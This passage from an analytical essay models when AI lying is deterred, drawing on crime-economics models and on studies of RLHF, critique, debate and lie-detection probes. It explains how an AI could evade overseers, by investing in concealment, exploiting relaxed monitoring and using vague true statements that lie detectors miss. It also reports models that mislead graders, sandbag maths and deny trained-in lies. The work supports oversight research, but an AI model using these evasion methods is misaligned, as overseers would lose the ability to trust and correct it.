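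Effort spent on hiding lies can offset much of a higher penalty. The earlier AI gains 10 from a successful lie and loses 90 from a failed one, so 100 is at stake. Suppose the overseer catches 36% of lies that the AI does nothing to hide, and that x units of effort divide this chance by 1 + x. The AI does best with 5 units, which lower p to 6%. Its expected loss from being caught is then 6, and adding the 5 units of effort gives a total of 11. This is more than the 10 it could gain, so honesty is still slightly better. If the penalty rises from 90 to 390, the AI would put in 11 units and p would fall to 3%. The total would then be 23, about double what it was, although the penalty has more than quadrupled.

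A more capable AI can probably hide a lie more easily. If each unit of effort costs a quarter as much, the original penalty of 90 no longer deters lying, because a lie that gains the AI 10 now costs it 5.75. The smallest penalty that deters lying rises from about 74 to about 282, and a lie told under that penalty would have less than a 2% chance of being caught.

In this example, a larger penalty always makes lying less attractive, if only slightly. Friehe and Miceli show that this holds generally as long as enforcement effort stays the same. Crime can rise with the penalty only if the enforcer cuts back, which may happen when hiding makes each unit of enforcement less productive. Even then, an enforcer who counts only the harm from crime and the cost of enforcement is better off, because the savings exceed the harm from the extra crime. A laboratory that threatened severe consequences for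 lying and then monitored less would likewise be accepting more lying in exchange for lower monitoring costs.

*Detection Avoidance and Deterrence* (Langlais, 2008) extends Malik's model to the case where avoidance and enforcement are strategic complements, and finds that harsher policies can reduce arrests while increasing crime. A drop in the number of lies caught is therefore weak evidence of honesty.

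### Concealment as a one-off investment

So far the AI has spent resources on hiding each lie separately. The result changes if it can learn a skill once and use it to hide every lie. Suppose an AI has twenty chances to lie, worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and keeps its gains even when caught. The overseer catches 20% of its lies, or 2% if the AI first spends 150 on learning to hide them.

| Penalty | Does the AI learn to hide? | Lies worth telling | Lies caught on average | AI's net gain |
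|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | No | 10 | 2 | 55 |
| 50 | Yes | 19 | 0.4 | 40 |
| 75 | No | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| 75 | Yes | 19 | 0.4 | 30.5 |

When the penalty rises from 50 to 75, the AI goes from doing better without the skill to doing better with it, and the number of lies it tells rises from ten to nineteen. An overseer who counted only the lies they caught would see a drop from two to fewer than one, and might think the tougher penalty had reduced lying. Stanley (1995) makes the general point that a higher sanction always leaves the criminal worse off but may still increase crime.

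Better detection can backfire in the same way. If the overseer kept the penalty at 50 and raised its detection rate for unhidden lies from 20% to 30%, the AI would again learn to hide its lies and tell nineteen of them, provided hiding them still cut the detection rate to 2%. Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, likewise find that neither more punishment nor more enforcement necessarily deters offenders who can take steps to avoid punishment.

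For a trained model, most of the effort of concealment probably comes once, during training, rather than with each lie. Once training has taught a model to tell lies that its detector misses, telling another takes almost no extra effort.

Avoidance can also make each offence worse. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) apply the idea to price-fixing cartels and find that a higher fine can lead to a larger overcharge, because better-hidden cartels can raise prices further. In their model, this happens only when a leniency programme is in force.

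Sanchirico argues that punishing the cover-up as well does not remove the difficulty, because offenders then have reason to hide the cover-up too. He prefers investigative procedures that make hiding harder by exploiting people's cognitive limits and the fragility of their agreements to collude. Both weaknesses may be smaller in AI systems more capable than their overseers, especially if the colluders are copies of one model.

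Tabbach points out in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance* that avoidance isn't pure waste, because the effort of hiding burdens offenders and can therefore stand in for punishments that are expensive to society, such as prison. In the first example above, this effort made up 5 of the 11 units that kept the AI honest, but its contribution shrinks as concealment gets easier.

### Overseers who relax when they find nothing

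The overseer's choices can also reduce p. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) models an inspector who uses past detections to decide how closely to watch, while the risk of violations changes unseen. A short-sighted inspector stops watching whenever the risk looks low, and so doesn't find out when it rises. In the long run, such an inspector does no better than one who ignores the data.

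An inspector who also values information keeps watching during quiet periods, and violations fall because offenders expect this. The advantage disappears if offenders can see the same detection history as the inspector. A capable AI would be in that position if it could work out what its overseer had caught, and so when the overseer was likely to relax.

### When better detection brings more lies

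In the models so far, offenders dislike being caught. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) instead models a sender who cares only about what a receiver does. The sender wants the receiver to approve whether the state of the world is good or bad, but the receiver wants to approve only in the good state. Before learning the state, the sender commits to a rule for what to say in each, and the receiver knows the rule.

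For an AI, the good state might be that a piece of its work is sound, and the receiver might be an overseer deciding whether to accept it. Let m be the share of work that is sound, and t how confident the overseer must be that a piece is sound before approving it (t is a level of belief here, not a true positive rate). Assume m is below t, so the overseer would reject everything if the AI said nothing. A lie detector flags each lie with probability q and never flags an honest report.

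The AI calls all its sound work sound, and it also calls a share L of its unsound work sound. A flag on such a claim proves that the work is unsound, and the overseer rejects it. If no flag appears, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the work is sound at

m / [m + (1 − m)L(1 − q)].

The AI wants L as high as possible while this chance stays at or above t. Setting the two equal gives

L = m(1 − t) / [(1 − m)t(1 − q)],

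up to a maximum of 1. The better the detector, the more an unflagged claim is worth, and the AI spends the extra credibility on more lies. The share of unsound work that gets through on an undetected lie is L(1 − q), in which q cancels out.

Suppose 30% of the work is sound and the overseer accepts work only if it is at least 50% confident that the work is sound. Then L, the share of unsound work that the AI claims is sound, is 43% with no detector and 86% with a detector that flags half of all lies. In both cases, 43% of the unsound work gets through. The overseer decides correctly 70% of the time, the same as if it rejected everything without reading it.

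L reaches 100% when q is about 57%. Min and Ederer's first proposition gives the same threshold, 1 − m(1 − t)/[(1 − m)t], and the same lying rate below it. Above the threshold, the AI cannot add more lies of this kind, and better detection begins to hurt it. The table applies their formulas to the example.

| Chance q that the detector flags a lie | Unsound work the AI calls sound | Sound work the AI calls unsound | Unsound work the overseer approves |
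|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43% | 0% | 43% |
| 25% | 57% | 0% | 43% |
| 50% | 86% | 0% | 43% |
| 60% | 99% | 8% | 41% |
| 80% | 95% | 56% | 24% |
| 90% | 97% | 77% | 13% |

In the third column, the AI calls its own sound work unsound because this lie can help it win approval whether or not the detector flags it. If the detector flags the lie, the overseer learns that the work is sound and approves it. If the detector misses it, the lie makes reports of unsound work less believable, so the overseer approves work reported as unsound too. As q rises past the threshold, the share of unsound work that the AI calls sound dips slightly and then climbs back towards 100%.

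Min and Ederer show that when detection is weak and false alarms are rare enough, the sender loses a little because the detector flags some of the sender's honest claims, but the receiver (here, the overseer) gains nothing.

### Why the usual prediction reverses

This AI faces no penalty for an exposed lie beyond the lie's failure. The overseer rejects the unsound work, as it would have done after an honest report. F is therefore zero in the break-even formula, and the AI can expect to gain from lying at any detection probability below 100%. The AI limits its lies only because it needs the overseer to believe them.

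Adding a penalty F for caught lies, which goes beyond Min and Ederer's paper, restores deterrence abruptly. A lie about unsound work is then worth (1 − q)B − qF on average, where q is the chance that it is caught and B is the gain if it isn't. The AI lies as much as its credibility allows while this value is positive, and stops once it turns negative. If the penalty equals the gain, lying rises from 43% to nearly 86% as q approaches 50%, then drops to zero. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 90, lying rises only to 48% before stopping when q reaches 10%.

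As an AI outgrows its overseer, it would move through these figures in reverse. If the penalty equals the gain, the AI stays honest while q is above 50%. If q falls to 40%, it lies about 71% of its unsound work. If q then falls to 10%, the lying rate drops to 48%. This could look like an improvement in honesty, but 43% of unsound work still gets through.

The result also depends on the AI committing in advance to how often it will lie. An AI free to choose case by case would call all its unsound work sound, and with a weak detector the overseer would stop believing it. Training may create something like commitment, since it fixes a model's habits across many conversations and an overseer can learn how often the model lies. But those habits need not settle at the rate of lying that just keeps the overseer persuaded.

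Min and Ederer also consider a sender whose commitment holds only some of the time. In the example above, the sender can still cancel out a detector that flags half of all lies if its commitment holds at least 14% of the time. Without a detector, its commitment must hold at least 57% of the time for it to persuade the receiver at all. Better detection can therefore make persuasion possible and harm the receiver. In one of their cases, the receiver's share of correct decisions rises from 67% to 75% as q approaches 25%, then falls back to 67%.

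### Partly shared interests

Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and consequences*, studies a similar detector in a model without commitment, where the sender's and receiver's interests partly coincide. Complete honesty is possible in this model even when the detector catches fewer than half of all lies. According to Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, this requires a small enough gap between what the sender and receiver want, known as the sender's bias. A sender with a small bias gains little from misleading the receiver, so a modest risk of exposure can outweigh the gain.

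Even here, a higher chance of detection can make complete honesty impossible. Balbuzanov finds that if the sender can make only precise claims, complete honesty is possible when detection is certain and over a middle range of probabilities, but not when detection is just short of certain. If the sender may be vague, complete honesty is possible whenever the probability of detection is high enough.

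In Sadakane and Tam's model, the receiver decides when to pay for an inspection, and the sender again always wants the receiver to take a higher action. In the best outcome for the receiver, senders with the worst news lie, those with middling news make vague but true statements, and those with the best news tell the precise truth. Inspection costs the receiver as much as the resulting information is worth, so the receiver gains only because the threat of inspection deters some lies.

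Which of these conflicting models applies depends on how far the AI's aims differ from the overseer's and whether the AI loses anything if its lies are exposed. An overseer can't learn either from a detector's accuracy on a test set.

### Counting lies and counting harm

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) distinguishes between lying, deception and damage, which a single count of lies does not separate. Whether a statement is a lie depends on its accepted meaning, whether it deceives depends on how the audience interprets it, and whether it does damage depends on the consequences. Lying and deception can each occur without the other.

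Both happen in Min and Ederer's model. When the detector flags 80% of lies, the AI lies about its sound work 56% of the time, and the overseer still approves all of that work. The overseer also approves 24% of the unsound work. Undetected lies account for 19 of those points, and the other 5 come from accurate reports that the work is unsound, which the overseer no longer trusts enough to act on.

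An AI that can make vague statements can do the same harm without lying. Suppose the AI may also say that the work "is either sound or unsound", which is always true. It can say this about all its sound work and 43% of its unsound work, and admit that the rest is unsound. The overseer then approves everything that gets the vague report, including the same 43% of unsound work as before. Even a perfect lie detector would find nothing, because the AI has told no lies. Min and Ederer show that lie detection is equally useless, however accurate it is, when there are three or more possible states, even if every statement must be precise.

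An overseer therefore has to measure the number of lies and the harm done by undetected ones separately, and the count of flagged lies measures neither. As the detection rate in the example rises from 0% to 50%, flagged lies rise from none to 43% of unsound work, but the same amount of unsound work gets through. To measure the harm, the overseer has to establish the truth about a random sample of all the work, flagged or not, by some means other than the detector, and count how often its own decision was wrong.

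## Human graders who cannot check the answer, and the help AI gives them

To find out whether an AI's work is sound, developers usually pay people to approve or reject its answers, then train the AI on those verdicts. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict human ratings, then adjust the AI until its answers score well with that model. When graders miss an error, training makes similar errors more common.

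### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF affects graders. They trained small models (about 7 billion parameters) on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Graders could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and graders had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on their own test cases.

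The passage task used two training signals, one that predicted how people had judged similar arguments and one that predicted votes on Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because graders in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests per program.

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers caught, before and after training | Share of all verdicts that were mistaken, before and after | Rise in approval (percentage points) |
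|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, past verdicts | 59% → 35% | 43% → 59% | 6 |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | 53% → 30% | 41% → 48% | 9 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 70% → 52% | 31% → 46% | 14 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the first row, graders ended up doing worse than a coin toss. If we ignore false alarms and apply the break-even formula to these chances of a lie passing, the penalty needed to deter the lie more than doubles in every row.

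The detection rate can fall like this even if the model has no plan to deceive. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers contain obvious errors, which graders catch 90% of the time, and half contain subtle ones, which they catch 20% of the time. Graders catch 55% overall. Answers with obvious errors pass 10% of the time and those with subtle errors pass 80% of the time, so if training shifts the mix in proportion to these pass rates, eight out of nine wrong answers will contain subtle errors. Graders will then catch only 28%, even though they are as careful as before and the model has gained no new knowledge.

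The trained models' errors were harder to spot. On the passage task, the models made up more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the grader wrote. One program that did so passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the grader's first test. Graders spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes judging them.

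When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong answers misled graders far less often, so the flawed reward caused the problem. They did not establish what the models believed, so the wrong answers may not have been lies. The time limits made the graders' job very hard, since most people would need about 15 minutes to read the passages. But the limits were the same before and after training, so they don't explain the drop in detection.

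The models got better at passing inspection but not at the tasks themselves. An AI can therefore pull ahead of its overseers in the one skill that matters for detection while its general ability stays the same.

### When checking is easier than producing

People who hope to oversee an AI more capable than themselves often rely on the idea that checking an answer takes less skill than producing one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 7,387 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 89 is right. If all of an AI's claims were this easy to check, a much weaker overseer could catch every false one.

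Few claims are so easy to check. Running a program on a test case shows only that it works in that case. A long argument is sound only if every step is, so an overseer has to check all of them before approving it. If one step out of fifty is false and the overseer has time to check ten at random, the chance of finding it is 20%. The chance would be far higher if someone pointed out the false step and the overseer could check it. Most proposals for AI help are meant to have an AI point out such steps.

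Some errors are hard to confirm even after they have been pointed out, and checking an answer can be harder than producing one. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that language models often fail to refute subtly wrong programs for problems they can solve themselves.

An answer may also contain no false steps. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examined solutions to science problems that reached the right answer by a shortcut and skipped the analysis the problem was supposed to test. AI judges tended to miss shortcuts on problems beyond their own ability. A checker that looked for faulty steps was a poor way to find shortcuts, and only about 42% of its flags fell on real ones. An AI could similarly mislead an overseer by leaving things out, although a shortcut is not itself a lie.

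### Models that point out flaws

In the simplest form of help, critique, a model lists the flaws in an answer before a person grades it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), graders who saw a model's critiques found more flaws of every severity in about the same time, and gave lower ratings. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) tested critic models, including CriticGPT, on code with deliberately inserted bugs. The critics caught many more of the bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors had experience with the programming language and typically spent 50 minutes on each task. Neither study involved an AI lying.

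Critics can also invent problems, which adds false alarms. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier work which found that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise. Whether p rises or falls as the capability gap widens depends on which effect is stronger.

Elasky and colleagues studied when critique helps, using weaker AI models to judge a stronger model's answers to programming tasks and logic puzzles. A critic said whether it agreed with each answer. In three of five model pairings, judges became clearly more accurate, and the share of wrong answers they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

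In the other two pairings, the critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also did much less checking themselves after a critic responded, and treated its objection as an opinion to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the wrong answers were mistakes rather than lies, but the pattern suggests that a critic helps only if it knows more than the judge and the judge still checks its claims.

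Using critique during training might also prevent the decline that Wen and colleagues saw. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge worked alone, the trained model's score kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to get wrong solutions approved. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

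A single model trained as both solver and critic at the same time. In early runs without a length limit, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but it also cut explanations that might have helped the judge. So the critic needs checking too, because training rewards it for persuading the judge whether or not its objections are sound.

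### Helpers that share the AI's mistakes

A critic that makes the same mistakes as the AI cannot correct them, and adding more critics helps only if their errors differ. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how much AI judges' errors overlap, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (the judges always fail together). Panels of copies of one small Qwen model scored between 0.94 and 0.97, while panels of a stronger model, MiniMax, scored about 0.7.

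Correlations this high remove most of the benefit of having many observers. If ten independent observers each notice 10% of lies, the chance that at least one notices a given lie is 65%, as calculated earlier. Under the statistical model that the researchers used for their panels, that chance falls to 19% at a correlation of 0.7 and to 11% at 0.95, barely above the 10% for a single observer.

Panels that mixed models from different companies, an obvious remedy, also did worse than they would have if the models' mistakes had been independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models judged 89.61% of answers correctly, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. The gain was small because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. All these judges were assessing ordinary errors. If the AI being judged is lying, the helper might also be a copy of it that shares its aims.

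### Graders who believe the AI is usually right

People have a different weakness, confirmation bias, which is the tendency to look for and give more weight to evidence that supports what they already think. A capable AI makes this worse, because its graders have good reason to expect it to be right.

Recchia and colleagues tested this with questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban that few participants could have answered unaided. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions and could revise their answers after questioning GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually right. The researchers had collected the AI's initial answers beforehand, and these were right for three of each person's four questions. Accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but people would have scored 75% by accepting the AI's initial answer every time.

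Overall accuracy doesn't show how rarely people caught an error, because someone who accepted everything the AI said would score 75% without catching any. The AI was initially wrong in 192 cases, and the 192 participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of them, or 38%. In 20 of those 72, the AI simply switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, or 21% of all its initial errors, the person drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. A deceptive AI that kept its story consistent would be harder to catch that way.

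Half the participants first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the AI's initial answer was wrong, but not overall.

The second study gave people more time and internet access. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online after reading GPT-4's answer. Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. Those with the list got 73% right, and those without it got 74%. After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. They may have found support for one detail of an answer and taken it as support for the whole.

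Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also got 73% right. Two of them scored higher than all 106 who had seen the AI's answers. The group is too small to show that working alone is better, but its results suggest that the AI's answers added little. In both studies, the AI made mistakes but showed no sign of intent to deceive.

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model beat both the model alone and unaided people. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse if they questioned the model for more than one turn. People may have succeeded by trusting their own knowledge where they had some and otherwise accepting the model's answer. If so, their advantage over the model alone will shrink as models become able to answer whatever their graders can.

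Graders may do better if the helper supplies evidence without giving an opinion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check sentences written by Google's Gemini model. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and people working alone judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least sure, a majority vote of several people was right 71% of the time, compared with 61% for the fact-checker.

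The researchers then gave graders different parts of the fact-checker's output for these uncertain sentences. Only search results with quoted evidence raised average accuracy significantly, from 69% to 73%. Graders who saw this evidence did better when the fact-checker's verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right, but misled graders when it was wrong. Showing arguments for both verdicts had no clear effect.

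Accepting the fact-checker's confident verdicts and sending the rest, with evidence, to people raised accuracy to 91.3%, higher than either the fact-checker or people achieved alone. But a false statement that the fact-checker confidently accepted would never have reached a person. The evidence also stopped helping once graders had more practice, and by then, seeing the fact-checker's full output made them less accurate than they were alone. The false sentences were ordinary mistakes, whereas an AI trying to deceive might choose sentences for which misleading evidence is easy to find.

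### Two models arguing before a judge

One of Engels and colleagues' four games is a debate, a format that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 for supervising AI systems more capable than their judges. Each debater gains from exposing the other's errors, and Irving and colleagues assumed that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. The debaters can also narrow a large question to a single disagreement that the judge can settle, if the question breaks down that way.

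Early results with human judges depended on what the judges could see. Short debates did not help people answer questions about a passage. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debaters could quote from a passage hidden from the judge. Judges there were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Their accuracy rose with the skill of the debaters but fell with the skill of the advisers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' errors in the consultancies arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

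This pattern matters as the capability gap grows, because it suggests that extra skill can help the judge when there is an opponent. Results from Engels and colleagues' Debate game seemed to support this, since stronger AI judges did better while stronger debaters did not. But Recchia and colleagues object that the questions never got harder, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers.

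*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with consultancy, which uses a single adviser, on claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views of the disease and half were sceptics. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o, which cited sources and answered judges' questions. Judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with debate, and went from 61% to 60% with a single adviser. When a single adviser argued for a falsehood that the judge had at first rejected, it changed the judge's mind about half the time.

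Mainstream judges gained most from having an opponent present. A single adviser lowered their accuracy from 63% to 56%, while debate raised it from 64% to 71%. Sceptics improved with either, and the difference between the two methods was small enough to be due to chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and took its topics from little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the 507 participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among those who read a debate and fell from 51% to 49% among those who questioned a single adviser. The debate group's larger rise partly reflects its lower starting accuracy, and the final figures are only nine points apart, which could be chance with fewer than 100 people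 in each group.

The published figures can be used to calculate the penalty each method would need to deter lying, using the condition that allows for false alarms. In a debate, every mistaken verdict also penalises an honest debater.

| Method | False answers rejected | True answers rejected | Smallest penalty that deters, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser (Rahman and colleagues) | 37% | 16% | 2.9 |
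| Questioning the AI (Recchia and colleagues) | 38% | 18% | 3.2 |
| Debate (Rahman and colleagues) | 70% | 30% | 0.7 |
| Debate (Carro and colleagues) | 58% | 42% | 2.8 |

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, debate cut the penalty needed to deter lying by about three quarters. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judges caught more falsehoods with debate than with a single adviser, but they rejected so many true answers that the required penalty was hardly lower. These results are only rough guides to deterrence, since the AI systems faced no such penalties. In both experiments, the debaters and single advisers who argued for falsehoods did so because the researchers assigned them that side. This resembles lying but doesn't show when an AI would choose to lie.

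Carro and colleagues also tried to improve on a single judge by combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence. Accuracy reached 65%, up from 46% before the debate. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not help. The most confident judges, those at least 85% sure, were more reliable. They were right 75% of the time but made up only about 28% of the total.

Replacing human judges with AI models gave mixed results. When the models were given no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after the debate, compared with a rise from 91% to 93% when they gave it a true belief. Debate seems to have strengthened whatever view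 Claude Sonnet 4 started with, although some other models corrected a few of their false beliefs.

An honest debater's advantage also depends on judges looking past presentation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, but neither could invent facts. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, by adding length, jargon or fallacies, or by choosing which information came first. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right.

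The true effect could be from about 3 to 14 points. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side with the biased arguments, and those who did were less likely to choose that side.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest debater, who accused the real culprit, spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but they used only four stories and never changed the order within a story. The two stories in which the honest debater spoke first may have been easier to judge.

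Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. They may have been better judges to begin with, but the difference fits Jain and colleagues' finding that evidence helps graders more than verdicts do. But *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater can influence how a judge interprets even true evidence by choosing how to frame it. The debater accusing the innocent suspect could mislead judges using only true facts, so checking those facts one by one would not have exposed the deception.

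## Whether larger models' lies are easier or harder to detect

Graders and critics catch a false answer by working out that it is false. A lie detector instead looks for signs that the AI believes the opposite of what it says, in its written reasoning, its answers to later questions or its internal state. The overseer then doesn't need to know the truth, so a lie detector might still work on an AI that knows far more than its overseer.

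Two studies suggest opposite answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested four lie detectors in *Did you lie?* All four did better on more capable models, at least when a prompt had told the models to lie. Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, looked for models that were hiding knowledge and found that the signs faded as model size increased.

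### How an activation probe works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Every layer produces a list of numbers for each token, known as activations. In a large model the list has thousands of entries. An activation probe is a small classifier that turns such a list into a score for how likely a statement is to be a lie. The commonest kind calculates

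P(lie) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The term w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results.

To find the weights, researchers collect activations from statements they have labelled as lies or as honest. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) also tested a simpler probe, whose weights are the average activations for lies minus the average activations for honest statements. Suppose each token had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) for lies and (1, 1) for honest statements. The weights would be (2, 0), so the probe would score new statements by the first activation alone.

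Both kinds of detector learn whatever distinguishes the lies from the honest statements in the labelled examples. If all the lies in those examples are denials and all the honest statements are admissions, the detector may learn to identify denials rather than lies.

Researchers must set a threshold score above which a probe flags a statement as a lie. They often choose the threshold that flags 1% of a model's answers to ordinary requests. To judge a probe without choosing a threshold, they report its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A probe with a good AUROC can still miss most lies if the threshold is high.

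### Four detectors on prompted lies

Cooney and colleagues' chain-of-thought judge is a lie detector that uses another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, to read a model's answer and the reasoning written before it. The researchers withheld the system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions, so that the judge couldn't see an order to lie. The judge checks whether the answer contradicts what the model seems to believe, then rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as a lie.

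The Apollo probe follows a design that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. Its training examples pair statements of fact with a prompt that calls for either honesty or deception, and the probe learns to distinguish the two cases using the activations at one layer. It scores a new answer by averaging over the answer's tokens.

For the new Did-You-Lie probe, the researchers ask the model after an answer whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the activations at the token where the model replies yes or no. The training examples are questions about which country a famous city is in. Some prompts tell the model to be honest, some to lie and then confess, and some to lie and then deny it. The model replies "no" both when it was honest and when it denies a lie, so the probe has to distinguish these cases by something other than the reply itself.

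The unrelated-questions classifier doesn't need the model's activations. After a statement, the researchers ask the model 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects and record how much more probable "yes" is than "no" for each. The classifier learns how these 50 numbers shift after a lie.

The researchers trained the two probes and the classifier separately for each model. For the test, each model answered trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that induced lying through pressure, role-play or plain instruction. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, as evidence that it knew the answer. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to maintain the lie if challenged.

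They ran this test on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters and measured capability with an index that combines many benchmarks. Balanced accuracy rose with capability for all four detectors, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The table's first two columns average the per-model results at each end of the index, and the last column gives the median for models trained to lie.

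| Detector | Eleven least capable models | Eleven most capable models | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought judge | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Apollo probe | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Much of the judge's improvement arises because three of the eleven least capable models write no reasoning before they answer. This left the judge little to evaluate, and it scored between 0.53 and 0.60 on them. Without these three models, its average for that group is 0.92. The other trends are noisy. For example, the Did-You-Lie probe reached only 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model tested.

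Prompted lies may also be unusually easy to detect. The Apollo probe learns to recognise the effect of a deceptive prompt, and every lie in this test followed such a prompt. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a study of detectors used during training, reports separate results for deceptive answers prompted by an added instruction and for spontaneous ones. The AUROC for the prompted answers was between 0.90 and 1.00. Spontaneous deception was easier to detect in the larger model with one detector, whose AUROC was 0.61 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.72 for one with 70 billion. A detector trained on different data did no better on the larger model, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.53 respectively.

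### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known bad trait, to study lies that no prompt had requested. They started from two versions of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Some assume that the user is a woman, or a man, and deny knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately get maths questions wrong when asked in English, invent citations about AI safety, or quietly promote themselves, and deny doing so.

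For each trait, the researchers wrote a prompt describing the hidden behaviour and collected the original model's answers to about 2,000 questions under that prompt. Another model lightly edited the answers. The researchers then trained the Qwen model on the edited answers with the prompt removed, so that it learned to behave as if the prompt were still there.

The judge remained accurate on these models, but the other three detectors' median balanced accuracies fell from between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies to between 0.50 and 0.65. The Did-You-Lie probe's drop may be larger than the difference in medians, since it had scored 0.93 and 0.88 on prompted lies by the two Qwen models from which the researchers built the organisms.

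If each detector flagged 1% of honest answers, as intended, these figures are also the shares of lies caught. The Apollo probe's share fell from 71% to 5%. Under the condition that allows for false alarms, the smallest penalty that deters a lie then rises from 0.4 to about 24 times the gain from lying. For the Did-You-Lie probe, it rises from 0.6 to 2.3 times the gain. The unrelated-questions classifier flagged lies no more often than honest answers, so no penalty would deter lying.

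The Apollo probe's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, so lies still tended to score higher than honest answers, but most lies scored below the threshold. An overseer could lower the threshold and accept more false alarms, but would need examples of these lies to know where to set it.

A further test helped to explain the failures. The researchers took a Qwen model that had not been trained to tell these lies and instructed it to tell them, using the prompt about the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still did no better than chance, so they failed to detect this kind of lie whether or not the model had been trained to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so the training probably caused its earlier failure.

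### Establishing what a model believes

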